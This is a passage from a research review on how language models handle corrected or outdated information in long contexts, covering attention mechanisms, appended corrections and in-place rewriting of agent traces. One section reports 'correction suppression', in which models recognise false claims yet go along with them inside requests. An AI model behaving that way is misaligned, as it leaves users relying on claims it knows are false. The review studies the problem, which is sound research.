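In Qwen2.5-7B, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly, after adjustment for prompt length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only 1.2 points and could be zero. The researchers use "attention drift" to mean attention that favours old values over the current one. They compared dialogues with a conflicting update to dialogues of equal length without one, and found that attention shifted towards the old value in all five models with reliable controls. The shift also appeared when the answers were right, so drift doesn't always lead to an error.

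To test whether attention causes the errors, the researchers took 120 prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B had failed and built a version of each on which it succeeded. They kept the values and their positions the same but changed the variable names in the earlier lines, so "port = 8080" might become "mast = 8080". They then copied one part of the model's computation from the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of the score difference between the two runs this recovered. A result of 100% means full recovery, and a negative result means the model favoured the old value even more strongly.

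| Part copied from the successful run | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Activations in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Activations in late layers | 78.1% |
| Key vectors of the old values | 49.2% |
| Key vector of the current value | −21.3% |

The high figure for late layers is less informative than the key-vector results, because activations so close to the output may already contain the answer. Changing how the old values matched the question restored about half of the difference, while changing the current value's key vector made the result worse. This suggests that the old values match the question too well.

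Guo and colleagues also corrected answers by changing attention directly. In selected heads, they raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones. In five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, this corrected 84% to 95% of the errors in which the model gave an old value, and it preserved at least 98% of the correct answers. A cruder version with a fixed adjustment corrected only 13 of 491 errors in Qwen2.5-14B. The method depends on a program that has already identified the current value, so it is more useful as evidence about what causes the errors than as a way to fix them.

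Dokme and Heck found similar evidence in errors that arose without a staged series of changes. They replayed moments when a model had used an outdated detail in a search, but blocked its attention to the user's first mention of that detail. This corrected 17 of 28 errors (61%) in Qwen-7B and 47 of 121 (39%) in Llama-8B, while blocking unrelated text corrected 7% to 11%. The old mention therefore caused many of these errors, though most of Llama's remained.

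### How several old values can outweigh the current one

Guo and colleagues explain the competition with a simplified model that has a single attention layer. Suppose that the context contains one current value and k old values of the same variable, and that value i has the attention score sᵢ. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ).

Now suppose that every old value has the score s and the current value has a slightly higher score, s + 0.5. The current value's share of the attention is then

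e^(s + 0.5) / (e^(s + 0.5) + k · e^s) = 1 / (1 + k · e^(−0.5)).

The current value gets 62% of the attention when there is one old value, 45% when there are two and 17% when there are eight. Its score stays the same and each old value scores lower, but two or more old values together take most of the attention. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) also attributes the interference to the number of outdated entries.

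The current value needs an attention score at least ln k higher than those of k old values to keep at least half of the attention. That lead is about 2.1 for eight old values and 4.2 for 64. If the lead is fixed, the current value's share of attention falls almost linearly with ln k over the middle of its range. This resembles the decline that Wang and Sun measured, although a similar curve is weak evidence for the same cause.

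The simplified model, which leaves out a lot, assumes that the chance of giving each value equals that value's share of the attention. With eight old values, the current one has 17% and each old one about 10%, so the current value is still the most likely single answer. Guo and colleagues set the real models to choose the most probable token at each step, so under this assumption they would have given the current value. For such a model to make an error, a single old value must be more probable than the current one.

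An outdated value can win because a more recent value doesn't always get a higher attention score. Many models encode distance by rotating the query and key vectors, which makes the score rise and fall in waves as the distance grows. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single wave that repeats every ten positions. If the current value is one position from the question and an old value is five positions away, the odds favour the current value by about 6 to 1. Moving both five positions further away reverses the odds. Real models combine many waves and can learn to track order, so the example shows only that the design doesn't guarantee a preference for recent values. Having more old values in the context also increases the chance that one of them will score highly.

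The researchers found such a near tie in a real attention head of Pythia-160M, a very small model. When the model gave an old value, the current value scored on average 0.26 lower in that head than the strongest old value, which corresponds to odds of 0.77 to 1. However, the simplified model doesn't explain why longer prompts lowered accuracy in the overwrite test. In its formula, unrelated text takes attention from the old and current values in equal proportion, so it can't change which one wins.

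### Later text can bring the old value back

A model may favour the new value right after an update and switch back later. Guo and colleagues cut dialogues off at several points and asked Pythia-160M the same question each time. In 82 of the 121 dialogues that the model eventually got wrong, it switched to the old value only after more text followed the update. In the other 39, it already favoured the old value right after the update.

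They then repaired the update inside the model by replacing its key vector with one from a successful run. This corrected 92.8% of the failures when the question came immediately afterwards, but only 8.7% when the rest of the dialogue came first. That remaining text mentioned the old value again, so the experiment doesn't show that just any further text would have had this effect. The larger models in this test made too few errors for the researchers to repeat the analysis.

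Dokme and Heck found a similar change in larger models. Right after an update, all eight models relied more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four of the models relied about equally on both, while Llama-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and OLMo-32B relied more on the old mention.

Mentioning the old value again makes errors more likely. In some of Guo and colleagues' preference dialogues, the user says near the end that they are "still thinking about" an old choice. Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value in 84.8% of these dialogues. But a person might also take that remark as a change of mind, so the researchers replaced it with a statement that the old value was an earlier choice and no longer current. The rate fell to 25.5%, compared with 17.0% when the old value wasn't mentioned in that position.

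In a stricter test, the dialogues contained the same messages, and only the position of the historical mention changed. The question also included a note that later mentions of earlier choices were not updates. Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value in 14.8% of the 600 dialogues when the mention was far from the question and in 36.7% when it was near. GPT-4o never gave an old value in either position. Llama-3.1-8B showed no increase on another set of dialogues with a wider range of subjects. The effect is well established only for Qwen2.5-7B. It is relevant to repairs because a correction such as "the port is 9090, not 8080" also repeats the old value near the end of the context.

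### What strong models can and can't do

The strongest models no longer have trouble with simple overwriting. Guo and colleagues tested several models on dialogues in which an identifier, such as a pickup locker number, had 256 old values. GPT-4o, which was allowed one sentence of reasoning, gave the current value in 4 of 36 dialogues and an old one in the other 32. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were allowed much more reasoning, were right in all 36, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was right in 34. The researchers also had GPT-6 Astra check the answers to 50 other dialogues without seeing the solutions, and it worked out the correct state in all of them.

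Strong models also make good decisions when requirements change. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 had to book venues or schedule sessions after a long series of changes, exceptions and withdrawals. Each found the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. The remaining responses were incomplete, missing or in the wrong format, and none was a clear decision based on an old requirement.

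*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 correctly answered 92% of the questions about changed facts on LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, when it could read the full history. Its accuracy dropped to 77% when it had to rely on a limited memory that it maintained itself, so in this case keeping all the old values in view did less harm than having the model decide what to keep.

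Strong models fail when the current value depends on a long chain of changes. Guo and colleagues built logs for a warehouse and a software-release system in which 16 slots each hold one item. Each line describes an operation that cycles the contents of two, three or four slots, but lines marked as aborted or as part of a test environment have no effect. After 2,048 of these operations, the models had to name the item in a given slot. They received the starting contents, the rules and the complete log, but could not run code.

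| Model | Correct with the full log | Correct with the final contents of the slots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

GPT-5.6 Sol finished all 40 of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the limit of 128,000 output tokens nine times before it could answer, and it got 18 of its 31 finished answers right.

These results don't show that the old values distracted the models, because giving a model the final contents removes the whole calculation along with the old values. All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier, which is consistent with stale binding, but almost any wrong answer would do the same. With only 16 items moving around for 2,048 operations, most of them have probably been in any given slot at some point. In one failure, Opus traced the contents of a slot backwards through 210 moves without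 a mistake and then misread a single line.

A small follow-up suggests that stating the correct state partway through the log can help. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on all four logs from an earlier trial, but it got all four right when the researchers inserted the correct state before the last 512 operations and left the older part of the log in place. It also got all four right when the researchers removed the operations that didn't affect the answer. Four logs are too few to establish either effect.

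### Do models return the earliest value or a recent one?

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) argue that models favour the earliest information. They gave 39 models a task much like Wang and Sun's, with 46 categories and up to 300 values for each, and asked for either the first or the latest value. Every model did better overall on the first value. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was about 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early tokens gain influence because every later token can attend to them, but they didn't measure attention.

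A model may recall the first value well on request without giving it when asked for the latest one, so wrong answers about the latest value are better evidence that early values replace it. Chattaraj and Raj found that with three values per category, the outdated values given by mistake came from early positions, averaging 0.12 on a scale from 0 (the beginning) to 1 (the end). With more values, the average moved towards the middle.

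Guo and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they asked about one variable at a time. The table shows how often models that wrongly answered with an old value gave the most recent one, and how often they would have done so by choosing among the old values at random.

| Model | Old values in the prompt | Most recent old value | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 92 of 113 errors (81.4%) | 25% |
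| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 72 of 164 errors (43.9%) | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64 | 7 of 11 errors (63.6%) | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64 | 8 of 16 errors (50.0%) | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64 | 3 of 7 errors (42.9%) | 1.6% |

None of these errors was the first value. The numbers for the three larger models are small, but the preference for recent values is much stronger than chance would produce.

The amount of interference could explain part of the disagreement. Wang and Sun found that with few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the current one. With more updates, the errors spread to older values, and with the most updates, many came from the beginning of the stream. Guo and colleagues' models had to recall one variable, while those in the other two studies had to recall 46 at once. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati also asked about a single variable, but their intruding values came from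 an average of 13.8 positions back, which doesn't clearly support either side.

Interference can't explain why the wrong answers at the lowest level were early values in Chattaraj and Raj's study but recent ones in Wang and Sun's, which used nearly the same task. Average accuracy at that level was about 94%, so the errors may have come from a few weak models. Two of Chattaraj and Raj's figures are also hard to reconcile. They report that 14% of the intrusions at this level were the very first value, but their average position of 0.12 should mean that most were, since each category had only two old values.

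The same two studies differ on the effect of model size. Wang and Sun found that larger models were better at recalling the latest value, while Chattaraj and Raj found no significant relationship. But Chattaraj and Raj had to estimate the sizes of commercial models, and they list GPT-5 and the much cheaper GPT-5-nano at the same 2.5 trillion parameters. Wang and Sun's result is more reliable because it uses only open models.

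In direct counts, when models answer a question about a single variable with an outdated value, they tend to give a recent one. But rewriting only the most recent outdated value would leave many possible errors. When Qwen2.5-7B had eight outdated values in its context, more than half of its outdated answers came from the seven older ones.

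## Does a correction added at the end cancel the earlier statement?

An appended correction leaves the old statement in the context, so it works only if the model responds as if that statement were gone. The model has to detect that the new message contradicts something earlier, treat the new message as correct, use the new value in later answers, and revise the text it derived from the old value. In the port example, the model can fail at any of these steps.

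| Requirement | How it can fail in the port example |
|---|---|
| Notice the conflict | The command at step 15 lists forty open ports, and the agent doesn't connect 9090 with what it wrote at step 3 |
| Accept the correction | The agent assumes that 9090 belongs to another program and keeps looking for a crash |
| Override the old value | The agent agrees that the port is 9090 but writes 8080 in the documentation at step 30 |
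| Reach the dependent text | The agent uses 9090 from then on, but the script and the firewall rule still contain 8080 |

Most experiments test only one or two of these. An agent can pass a test that only requires it to state the port number after the correction, even if its script still calls the old port, 8080.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether models catch false input when told to. They took 400 maths questions and added plausible but wrong equations, of the kind a confused student might supply. They scored each model only on questions it had answered correctly without the equations, so a lack of knowledge can't explain much of the drop in accuracy.

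The false equations lowered accuracy in all eight models. An instruction to correct any misinformation raised accuracy in five and lowered it in three. Even with the instruction, accuracy stayed 10% to 72% below its original level. GPT-4o-mini did best, scoring 98.0% without the equations, 85.6% with them and 88.2% with the instruction added. Mixtral-8x7B fell from 76.9% to 26.4%, and the instruction lowered it further, to 21.4%.

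Feng and colleagues also examined the reasoning steps. With the instruction, 48.25% of responses corrected the misinformation accurately. Another 34.75% attempted a correction but missed errors or added new ones, and 17% made no attempt. The reasoning still followed the false equations 31% of the time, compared with 41.75% without the instruction.

A general instruction like this is weaker than an appended correction because it doesn't identify the wrong equation or supply the right one. The results therefore mainly show how hard it is for a model to find an error by itself. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

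A model may also be able to recognise a false claim and still not mention it. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) presented 300 false claims to eight models, first alone and then inside a request for a piece of work. They call it "correction suppression" when a model corrects a claim presented alone but goes along with it inside the request. GPT-5.1 corrected 289 of the claims when they were presented alone, then went along with 259 of those (89.6%) inside a request. The rate was 82.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus, the lowest of the eight.

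These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. The requests included an instruction that discouraged unsolicited comments, and the researchers had up to ten versions of the request for each claim. But an agent partway through a task is in a similar position, since its next instruction is usually to finish the script, not to check the port.

Even an obvious failure may not show which statement caused it. When the script gets a refused connection at step 9, the port, the address or the service itself could be wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes the same difficulty in conversations. In its example, a user wants a flight that leaves no earlier than 6 p.m., and the assistant records this as a flight before 6 p.m. The user rejects the proposed flight, but the rejection doesn't reveal which of the assistant's earlier inferences was wrong, so the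 misreading stays in place and keeps ruling out the right flight. A useful correction therefore has to identify the error as well as report the failure.

### Accepting the correction

Models differ widely in how readily they accept a correction. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answers of six simulated peers and asked again. When all six peers gave the correct answer, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers and Gemma-2-9B only 5.0%. But Qwen also abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers when all six peers gave the same wrong one, so its high correction rate is weak evidence that it can tell a good correction from a bad one.

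The peers in that test gave no reasons. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested much better feedback. They gave models up to ten further attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, using the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. All earlier attempts and explanations stayed in the context. They tested three Llama models, each with at least 70 billion total parameters or a mixture-of-experts design, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking.

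 The Llama models were Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout and Llama-4-Maverick.

Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers compared it with a target, the accuracy they estimate a model would reach if it used all the feedback. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the target on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For four of the tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini classified the problems that Claude never solved. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to Claude failing to use clear and accurate feedback.

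On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to an option that the feedback had already rejected. Jiang and colleagues sampled 25 answers at a time from two of the Llama models and discarded any that had already failed. Accuracy improved but stayed below the target. Neither the models' confidence in their first answers nor the popularity of the subject predicted which errors would persist.

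AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gap of 15% to 25% is about five to seven of them. The feedback also did not include the final answer, so a model had to accept the criticism and then solve a hard problem. A model has much less to do when a message states that the port is 9090.

### Overriding what came before

A model may keep using its earlier work even after it accepts new information. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split each of 600 tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average than when a single message contained the whole task. The performance of two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as that of the others.

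The models often proposed a full solution before they had all the requirements, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then built on that solution even when later messages contradicted it. In the coding and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 out of 100 on average when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, but the finished programs also appear to contain leftovers from earlier attempts, since correct programs from these conversations were 27% longer than correct programs written from a single message.

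Laban and Hayashi also tried adding a final message that restated every requirement. The table shows the average scores on four types of task.

| What the model read | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One message listing all the requirements | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| A conversation revealing them piece by piece | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| The same kind of conversation, then a message restating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |

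The restatement recovered about half of the loss. The newest message then contained the full list of requirements, as in the single-message version, yet the model still scored 14 to 18 points lower. The extra length may explain some of that gap, but the result is good evidence that complete and correct information at the end doesn't cancel the failed attempts above it.

Showing a model its errors next to their corrections can be worse than leaving the errors out. A common way to teach a model a classification task is to put a few correctly labelled examples in the prompt. In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) added the model's own wrong predictions alongside the correct labels, expecting the model to learn from the comparison. The model consistently did worse than with ordinary examples, and its performance fell further as the share of corrections grew.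 They conclude that the corrections confused the model about the task. The wrong labels did harm even though they belonged to examples other than the one being classified, which left the model no earlier answer to override.

Part of the reason may be that these models process text in one direction. A model computes an internal state for each token as it reads, and a correction added later can't change the states of the tokens before it.

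Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested this with sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted, until the word "ran" rules that out. In 24 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, the abandoned reading still affected how the models handled later sentences, about three quarters as strongly as a sentence in which the noun really was the object. Ding also tested statements that a later sentence corrected. In eight of nine models, the old value still influenced predictions, and in most of them this influence came through the text after the statement. A shift in probabilities doesn't always produce a wrong answer, so this test doesn't show how often the old value causes errors.

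### A direct test on models from 2026

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares appending a change to a task with stating the changed task directly. Its benchmark, Intent-Eval, has 414 tasks in maths, coding, database queries and tool use. In one version, a single message states only the changed task, for example by asking for the price of two bags. In the other, the message asks for the price of four bags, then proposes two instead and accepts the proposal. The correct answer is the same in both versions.

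Average accuracy was 90.9% with the direct statement and 85.1% with the appended change. The following results for each model combine the published scores for the four subjects.

| Model | Changed task stated directly | Original task with the change appended |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.2% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 94.4% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.8% | 92.5% |
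| Qwen3.6-27B | 94.2% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95.7% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.8% | 93.2% |

The two smallest models and Gemma lost the most, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 lost nothing. For these two, a single explicit change in the same message seems to work as well as a clean statement. In the other models, part of the loss may come from the appended version's extra length rather than from the old value, because no control added the same amount of harmless text.

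The test that spread the tasks over several messages did include such a control. Average accuracy was 55.4% in an uninterrupted conversation, 51.0% when the user asked two clarifying questions that changed nothing, and 49.9% when the user proposed a change and accepted it. Most of the drop came from the extra discussion, and the change itself added only about one point. An old requirement appeared in 31% of the new errors that followed an accepted change, so most of them had no visible connection to the old text.

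Some individual results were much worse than the averages. In the coding tasks, the only change was a new name for the function. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 99 of 100 tasks in the uninterrupted conversation but only 44 after the user accepted a new name. Clarifying questions alone reduced its score to 68. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 88 with or without the change, but clarifying questions reduced its score to 58.

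### Reaching the text built on the error

Feng and colleagues inserted an accurate correction at different points in a model's reasoning and found that it helped most at the first step. With the correction there, Llama-3.2-11B scored about 77%, compared with 38% when the false equations were left uncorrected and 88% without them. The 3B model rose from 38% to 71%, and the 1B model only from 41% to 47%.

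Later corrections helped less. For the 1B model, a correction after the first tenth of the steps could leave accuracy lower than no correction. By that point, the reasoning already contains results calculated from the false equation, and correcting the equation doesn't recalculate them. Similarly, correcting a port number doesn't update a script or firewall rule that already uses the old one.

Feng and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini to make its corrections in the first step. When instructed to correct misinformation, the trained model scored 95.7% whether or not the question came with false equations. This works for errors in the user's message, which are there before the reasoning begins, but it can't help with a claim that becomes outdated halfway through a task.

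In Intent-Eval, old values appeared in 48% of the new maths errors after an accepted change, compared with 31% across all subjects. The researchers suggest that when a number changes, the model has to redo several intermediate calculations and may reuse some of the old results.

Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, tested whether a correction affects conclusions that also depend on another fact. Llama-3.1-8B received a correction together with either an outdated text or its saved internal reading of that text. Shepard kept only questions that the model answered correctly from a corrected text and incorrectly from the outdated one. When a question required combining two facts, the model used the correction only about a third of the time. That share fell as more revisions accumulated beside the text, to less than a tenth at 512. Adding the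 same amount of text without any revisions did much less harm, so the competing updates mattered more than the length.

### A similar effect in people

Information can keep affecting people's reasoning after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still referred to the paint and gas when they explained the fire. The effect was weaker when the correction came with another explanation, such as arson. Reviews by Lewandowsky et al. (2012) and Ecker et al. (2022) found that corrections usually reduce people's reliance on false information but often don't eliminate it.

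The resemblance helps separate remembering a correction from reasoning with it. An agent makes the same kind of mistake when it can state the new port but still writes the old one into a file. Qu and colleagues also cite this research to explain why bare answers from peers corrected so few errors in their test.

But people and models may behave similarly for different reasons. People reconstruct events from memory, and one explanation of the effect is that a correction leaves a gap in their account of what happened. A language model has the exact text of both statements in its context, and the evidence on attention and copying suggests other causes for its errors. Remedies that work for people may therefore not work for models. Some remedies for models are also impossible for people, such as deleting the false statement before the next request.

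### When appending is enough

Appending a correction is often much better than making none. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured how often models fixed flawed responses with and without a user's comments.

On the realistic examples in *User Feedback*, a larger model resolved 89% of the issues when the comments were included and 70% when they were not. A smaller model resolved 53% with the comments and 26% without them.

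The wording of a correction can matter more than where it appears. Llama-3.1-8B used Shepard's corrections more than nine times out of ten when they named the question they applied to, but only about one time in ten when they gave just a labelled value. Naming the question also made the model adopt false values almost as readily as true ones.

The number of competing versions also matters. A single change in one message did not hurt GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5, but after hundreds of revisions, Llama-3.1-8B almost never used the relevant one. Reasoning before answering can help a model handle more old values. With it, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found the current identifier among 256 old ones. But reasoning isn't always enough, since o3 and DeepSeek-R1 still lost track of long conversations and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still failed to use good feedback while thinking.

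In the port example, appending a correction is therefore most likely to work if it comes early, there is only one old port number, and a capable model has time to reason. The correction should also name what needs to change, as in "The service listens on 9090, so update the health-check script and the firewall rule." If the message is only "the port is 9090", the agent has to find the affected text itself. The writer of the longer message has to know what was built on the old number, which may be harder to establish than the port itself in a trace with hundreds of steps.

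## How does rewriting in place work, and what is the argument for it?

In full, rewriting in place takes five steps:

1. A program splits the context into units, such as single messages, tool results or sentences.
2. An external verifier checks each unit.
3. The program keeps every unit that passes, word for word.
4. A rewriter replaces every unit that fails with a corrected version in the same position.
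5. The program finds whatever depends on the replaced units, in the context and outside it, and repairs or removes it.

The first four steps are the fact rectification of Shen and colleagues. For a history H = [u₁, …, uₙ], a verifier V and a rewriter R, the result is

Rectify(H) = [ũ₁, …, ũₙ], where ũᵢ = uᵢ if V(uᵢ) = true, and ũᵢ = R(uᵢ) otherwise.

V checks each unit for truth, but the formula has no counterpart to step 5, which is a serious gap because dependent text often passes a check for truth. For example, if the agent writes that it created a script that calls port 8080, that statement is true even though the script is wrong.

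### The port example before and after

In the first version of the port example, 8080 was a wrong guess. The table shows that version's trace at step 15 and after a full repair.

| Step | Original trace | Repaired trace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The service listens on port 8080. | The service listens on port 9090. |
| 5 | Wrote a script that calls port 8080 every minute. | The health-check script calls port 9090 every minute. |
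| 7 | Opened port 8080 in the firewall. | The firewall allows port 9090. |
| 9 | Ran the script: connection refused. | (removed) |
| 10 | The service must be crashing on start-up. | (removed) |
| 11–14 | Read the start-up code to find the crash. | Read the start-up code. |
| 15 | Listed the open ports: 9090. | Listed the open ports: 9090. |

The new lines at steps 5 and 7 are true only if the repair has also changed the script on disk and the firewall rule. The repair also has to delete step 9, even though it was an accurate report, because next to a script that calls 9090 it would look like evidence that the service refuses connections on that port. Nobody has run the corrected script yet, so the agent still has to test it.

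Now suppose the repair changes only step 3. The trace then gives the port as 9090, but the later steps still contain a script and a firewall rule for 8080, a refused connection and a diagnosis of a crash. The diagnosis still leads the agent to the start-up code, and the model can still copy 8080 from the script or the firewall rule. The edit also removes the wrong line that explained why the script called 8080. Without that line, the model may take 8080 for a deliberate choice, such as the port of a proxy in front of the service.

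The stale version needs a different edit, because the successful test on port 8080 really happened. The rewriter should state when each port was in use, for example "The service listened on port 8080 until step 12 and has listened on 9090 since." The record of the test can then stay, but the script and the firewall rule still need to change. The drawback is that the old number remains in the context, where the model may use it.

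### Repairing the record but not the files

Repairing only the text can do more harm than repairing nothing. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agent runs at 319 points where the agent had entered a wrong value in a grid, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. They edited the trace, left the grid unchanged and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong squares that held the right value at the end.

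The models got 50% of these squares right with the original trace. They got 44% right when the trace was edited to show the agent entering the correct value, although the grid still held the wrong one. With a truthful note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value, they got 66% right, compared with 51% with an empty note of the same length.

Part of the loss may have occurred because the models treated the edited square as finished and never went back to it. But about two thirds of the loss came from other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues can't explain that part. A rewriter would make the same kind of false edit if it changed the port in the trace but left the script unchanged. The experiment didn't test a truthful in-place edit, which would have changed both the trace and the grid, so it is evidence only against incomplete rewrites.

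In a second experiment, the researchers used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and froze each run just after the agent had written something to a database. They then chose separately whether the trace showed success or failure and whether the database contained the change.

| | Trace reports failure | Trace reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing from the database | 45% of tasks completed | 28% |
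| Change present in the database | 38% | 49% |

The same two models did better when the trace matched the database, whether the action had succeeded or failed. In the tasks where the agent had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, and in 4% after a true success message. Opening a firewall port twice is harmless, but a repair that wrongly marks a payment as not yet made could lead an agent to pay twice.

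### Finding the dependent text

In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores the premises behind each conclusion and withdraws the conclusion if it loses that support. *PACMI* (2026) applies the idea to the memories of language-model agents, but in its benchmark, annotations supply the links between memories. An ordinary trace has no such links, so nothing at step 5 records that the number came from step 3.

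*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to infer the links. Its system, StateGraph, first collects pairs of statements that might be connected, for example because they concern the same task, a tool used one to produce the other, or the text contains a word like "because". The model then classifies each pair as having a strict link, a weak link or no link, based on whether the later statement would still hold if the earlier one were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same.

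When a statement changes, StateGraph follows the strict links outwards. Before it withdraws a statement, it looks for support that doesn't depend on the failed one. Applied to the port, the rules would work like this:

| Later item | Link to the port claim | Other support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script calls 8080 | Strict | None | Mark as outdated or recalculate |
| The firewall allows 8080, which a second service also needs | Strict | The second service | Keep |
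| The service probably runs on default settings | Weak | None | Mark as uncertain |
| The service is written in Python | None | Not needed | Keep |

The crash diagnosis is three links away from the port claim. It rests on the refused connection, which came from the script, which used the port. Distant consequences like this are the hardest to find. Wang and colleagues tested how well different systems identified statements that had lost their support. They ran every system on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and scored it on 50 test cases using F1, which penalises both missed statements and false alarms.

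| System | One link away | Three or more links away |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the full history, with no stored links | 64.2 | 25.7 |
| CUPMem, the method introduced with *STALE* | 75.8 | 49.1 |
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 75.1 |

Withdrawing every downstream statement would be simpler, but it would also withdraw valid ones. When the researchers had StateGraph mark every statement it reached as outdated, the share of valid statements it withdrew rose from 5.2% to 25.0%.

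These results are encouraging but limited. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, only ten of them involve three or more links, and the same model both proposes and checks the links. The initial search also found only 62.5% of the true links. StateGraph changes the status of entries in a memory store, so the test shows that a program can locate much of the dependent text but doesn't show that a rewriter can repair it.

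### Adaptive Context Refactoring

Shen and colleagues built fact rectification into a larger system, Adaptive Context Refactoring (ACR), in which two trained components manage the history for a separate model that answers the questions. The router reads the task description and the history, but not the newest question, and decides whether the history is likely to cause trouble. If so, it chooses one of six operations. The refactorer carries out that operation, and its output replaces the old history.

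Another of the six is path pruning, the system's form of rolling back, which keeps only the first k of t units:

Prune([u₁, …, uₜ]) = [u₁, …, uₖ], with k < t.

Fact rectification keeps every position, while pruning by this formula discards discoveries along with mistakes. Shen and colleagues' published pruning prompt is less drastic, because it includes an instruction to keep anything useful the agent discovered on the failed path.

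The prompt for fact rectification also differs from its formula in that it involves no separate verifier. One model both finds the contradictions and corrects them, treating the task description, the latest observation and the results of successful actions as reliable. It is supposed to change only the smallest conflicting passages and add no unsupported facts. This would work well in the port example, where the latest observation is the list of open ports, but it offers no protection if the latest observation is misleading.

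A system that can edit its history may edit too much, so the training includes examples of leaving it alone. During training, the question-answering model tries each task with the original history and with an edited one, which at first comes from a stronger model, GPT-5.2. The outcome determines what the example teaches:

- If the model fails with the original and succeeds with the edited history, the example teaches the edit.
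- If it does equally well with both and the edited history is much shorter, the example teaches the shortening.
- In all other cases, the example teaches the router to choose no operation.

The router is also prompted to intervene only when a problem is likely to affect the answer. If its output is malformed, the program passes the history on unchanged. Training used 3,800 examples in total.

Shen and colleagues tested ACR on seven sets of questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions and was also the base model for the router and refactorer. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly. Most questions in the first three sets need a single fact, while those in the other four need several facts combined.

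| Question set | ACR without training | ACR | Highest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 36.4 | 39.3 (Search-R1) |
| TriviaQA | 47.5 | 56.9 | 61.0 (Search-R1) |
| PopQA | 22.2 | 36.0 | 39.7 (Search-R1) |
| HotpotQA | 18.4 | 35.1 | 45.7 (HippoRAG) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 18.8 | 34.3 | 47.7 (HippoRAG) |
| MuSiQue | 8.5 | 16.7 | 25.9 (ITER-RETGEN) |
| Bamboogle | 15.7 | 36.4 | 40.0 (ITER-RETGEN and StepSearch) |

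Training clearly helped ACR, but on every dataset at least one rival scored higher. Search-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to search, beat ACR on all but MuSiQue. Some comparisons are uneven because HippoRAG ran on GPT-3.5. ACR also uses far fewer resources than Search-R1, which needed about 170,000 training examples and generated an average of 1,678 tokens per turn, compared with 279 for ACR.

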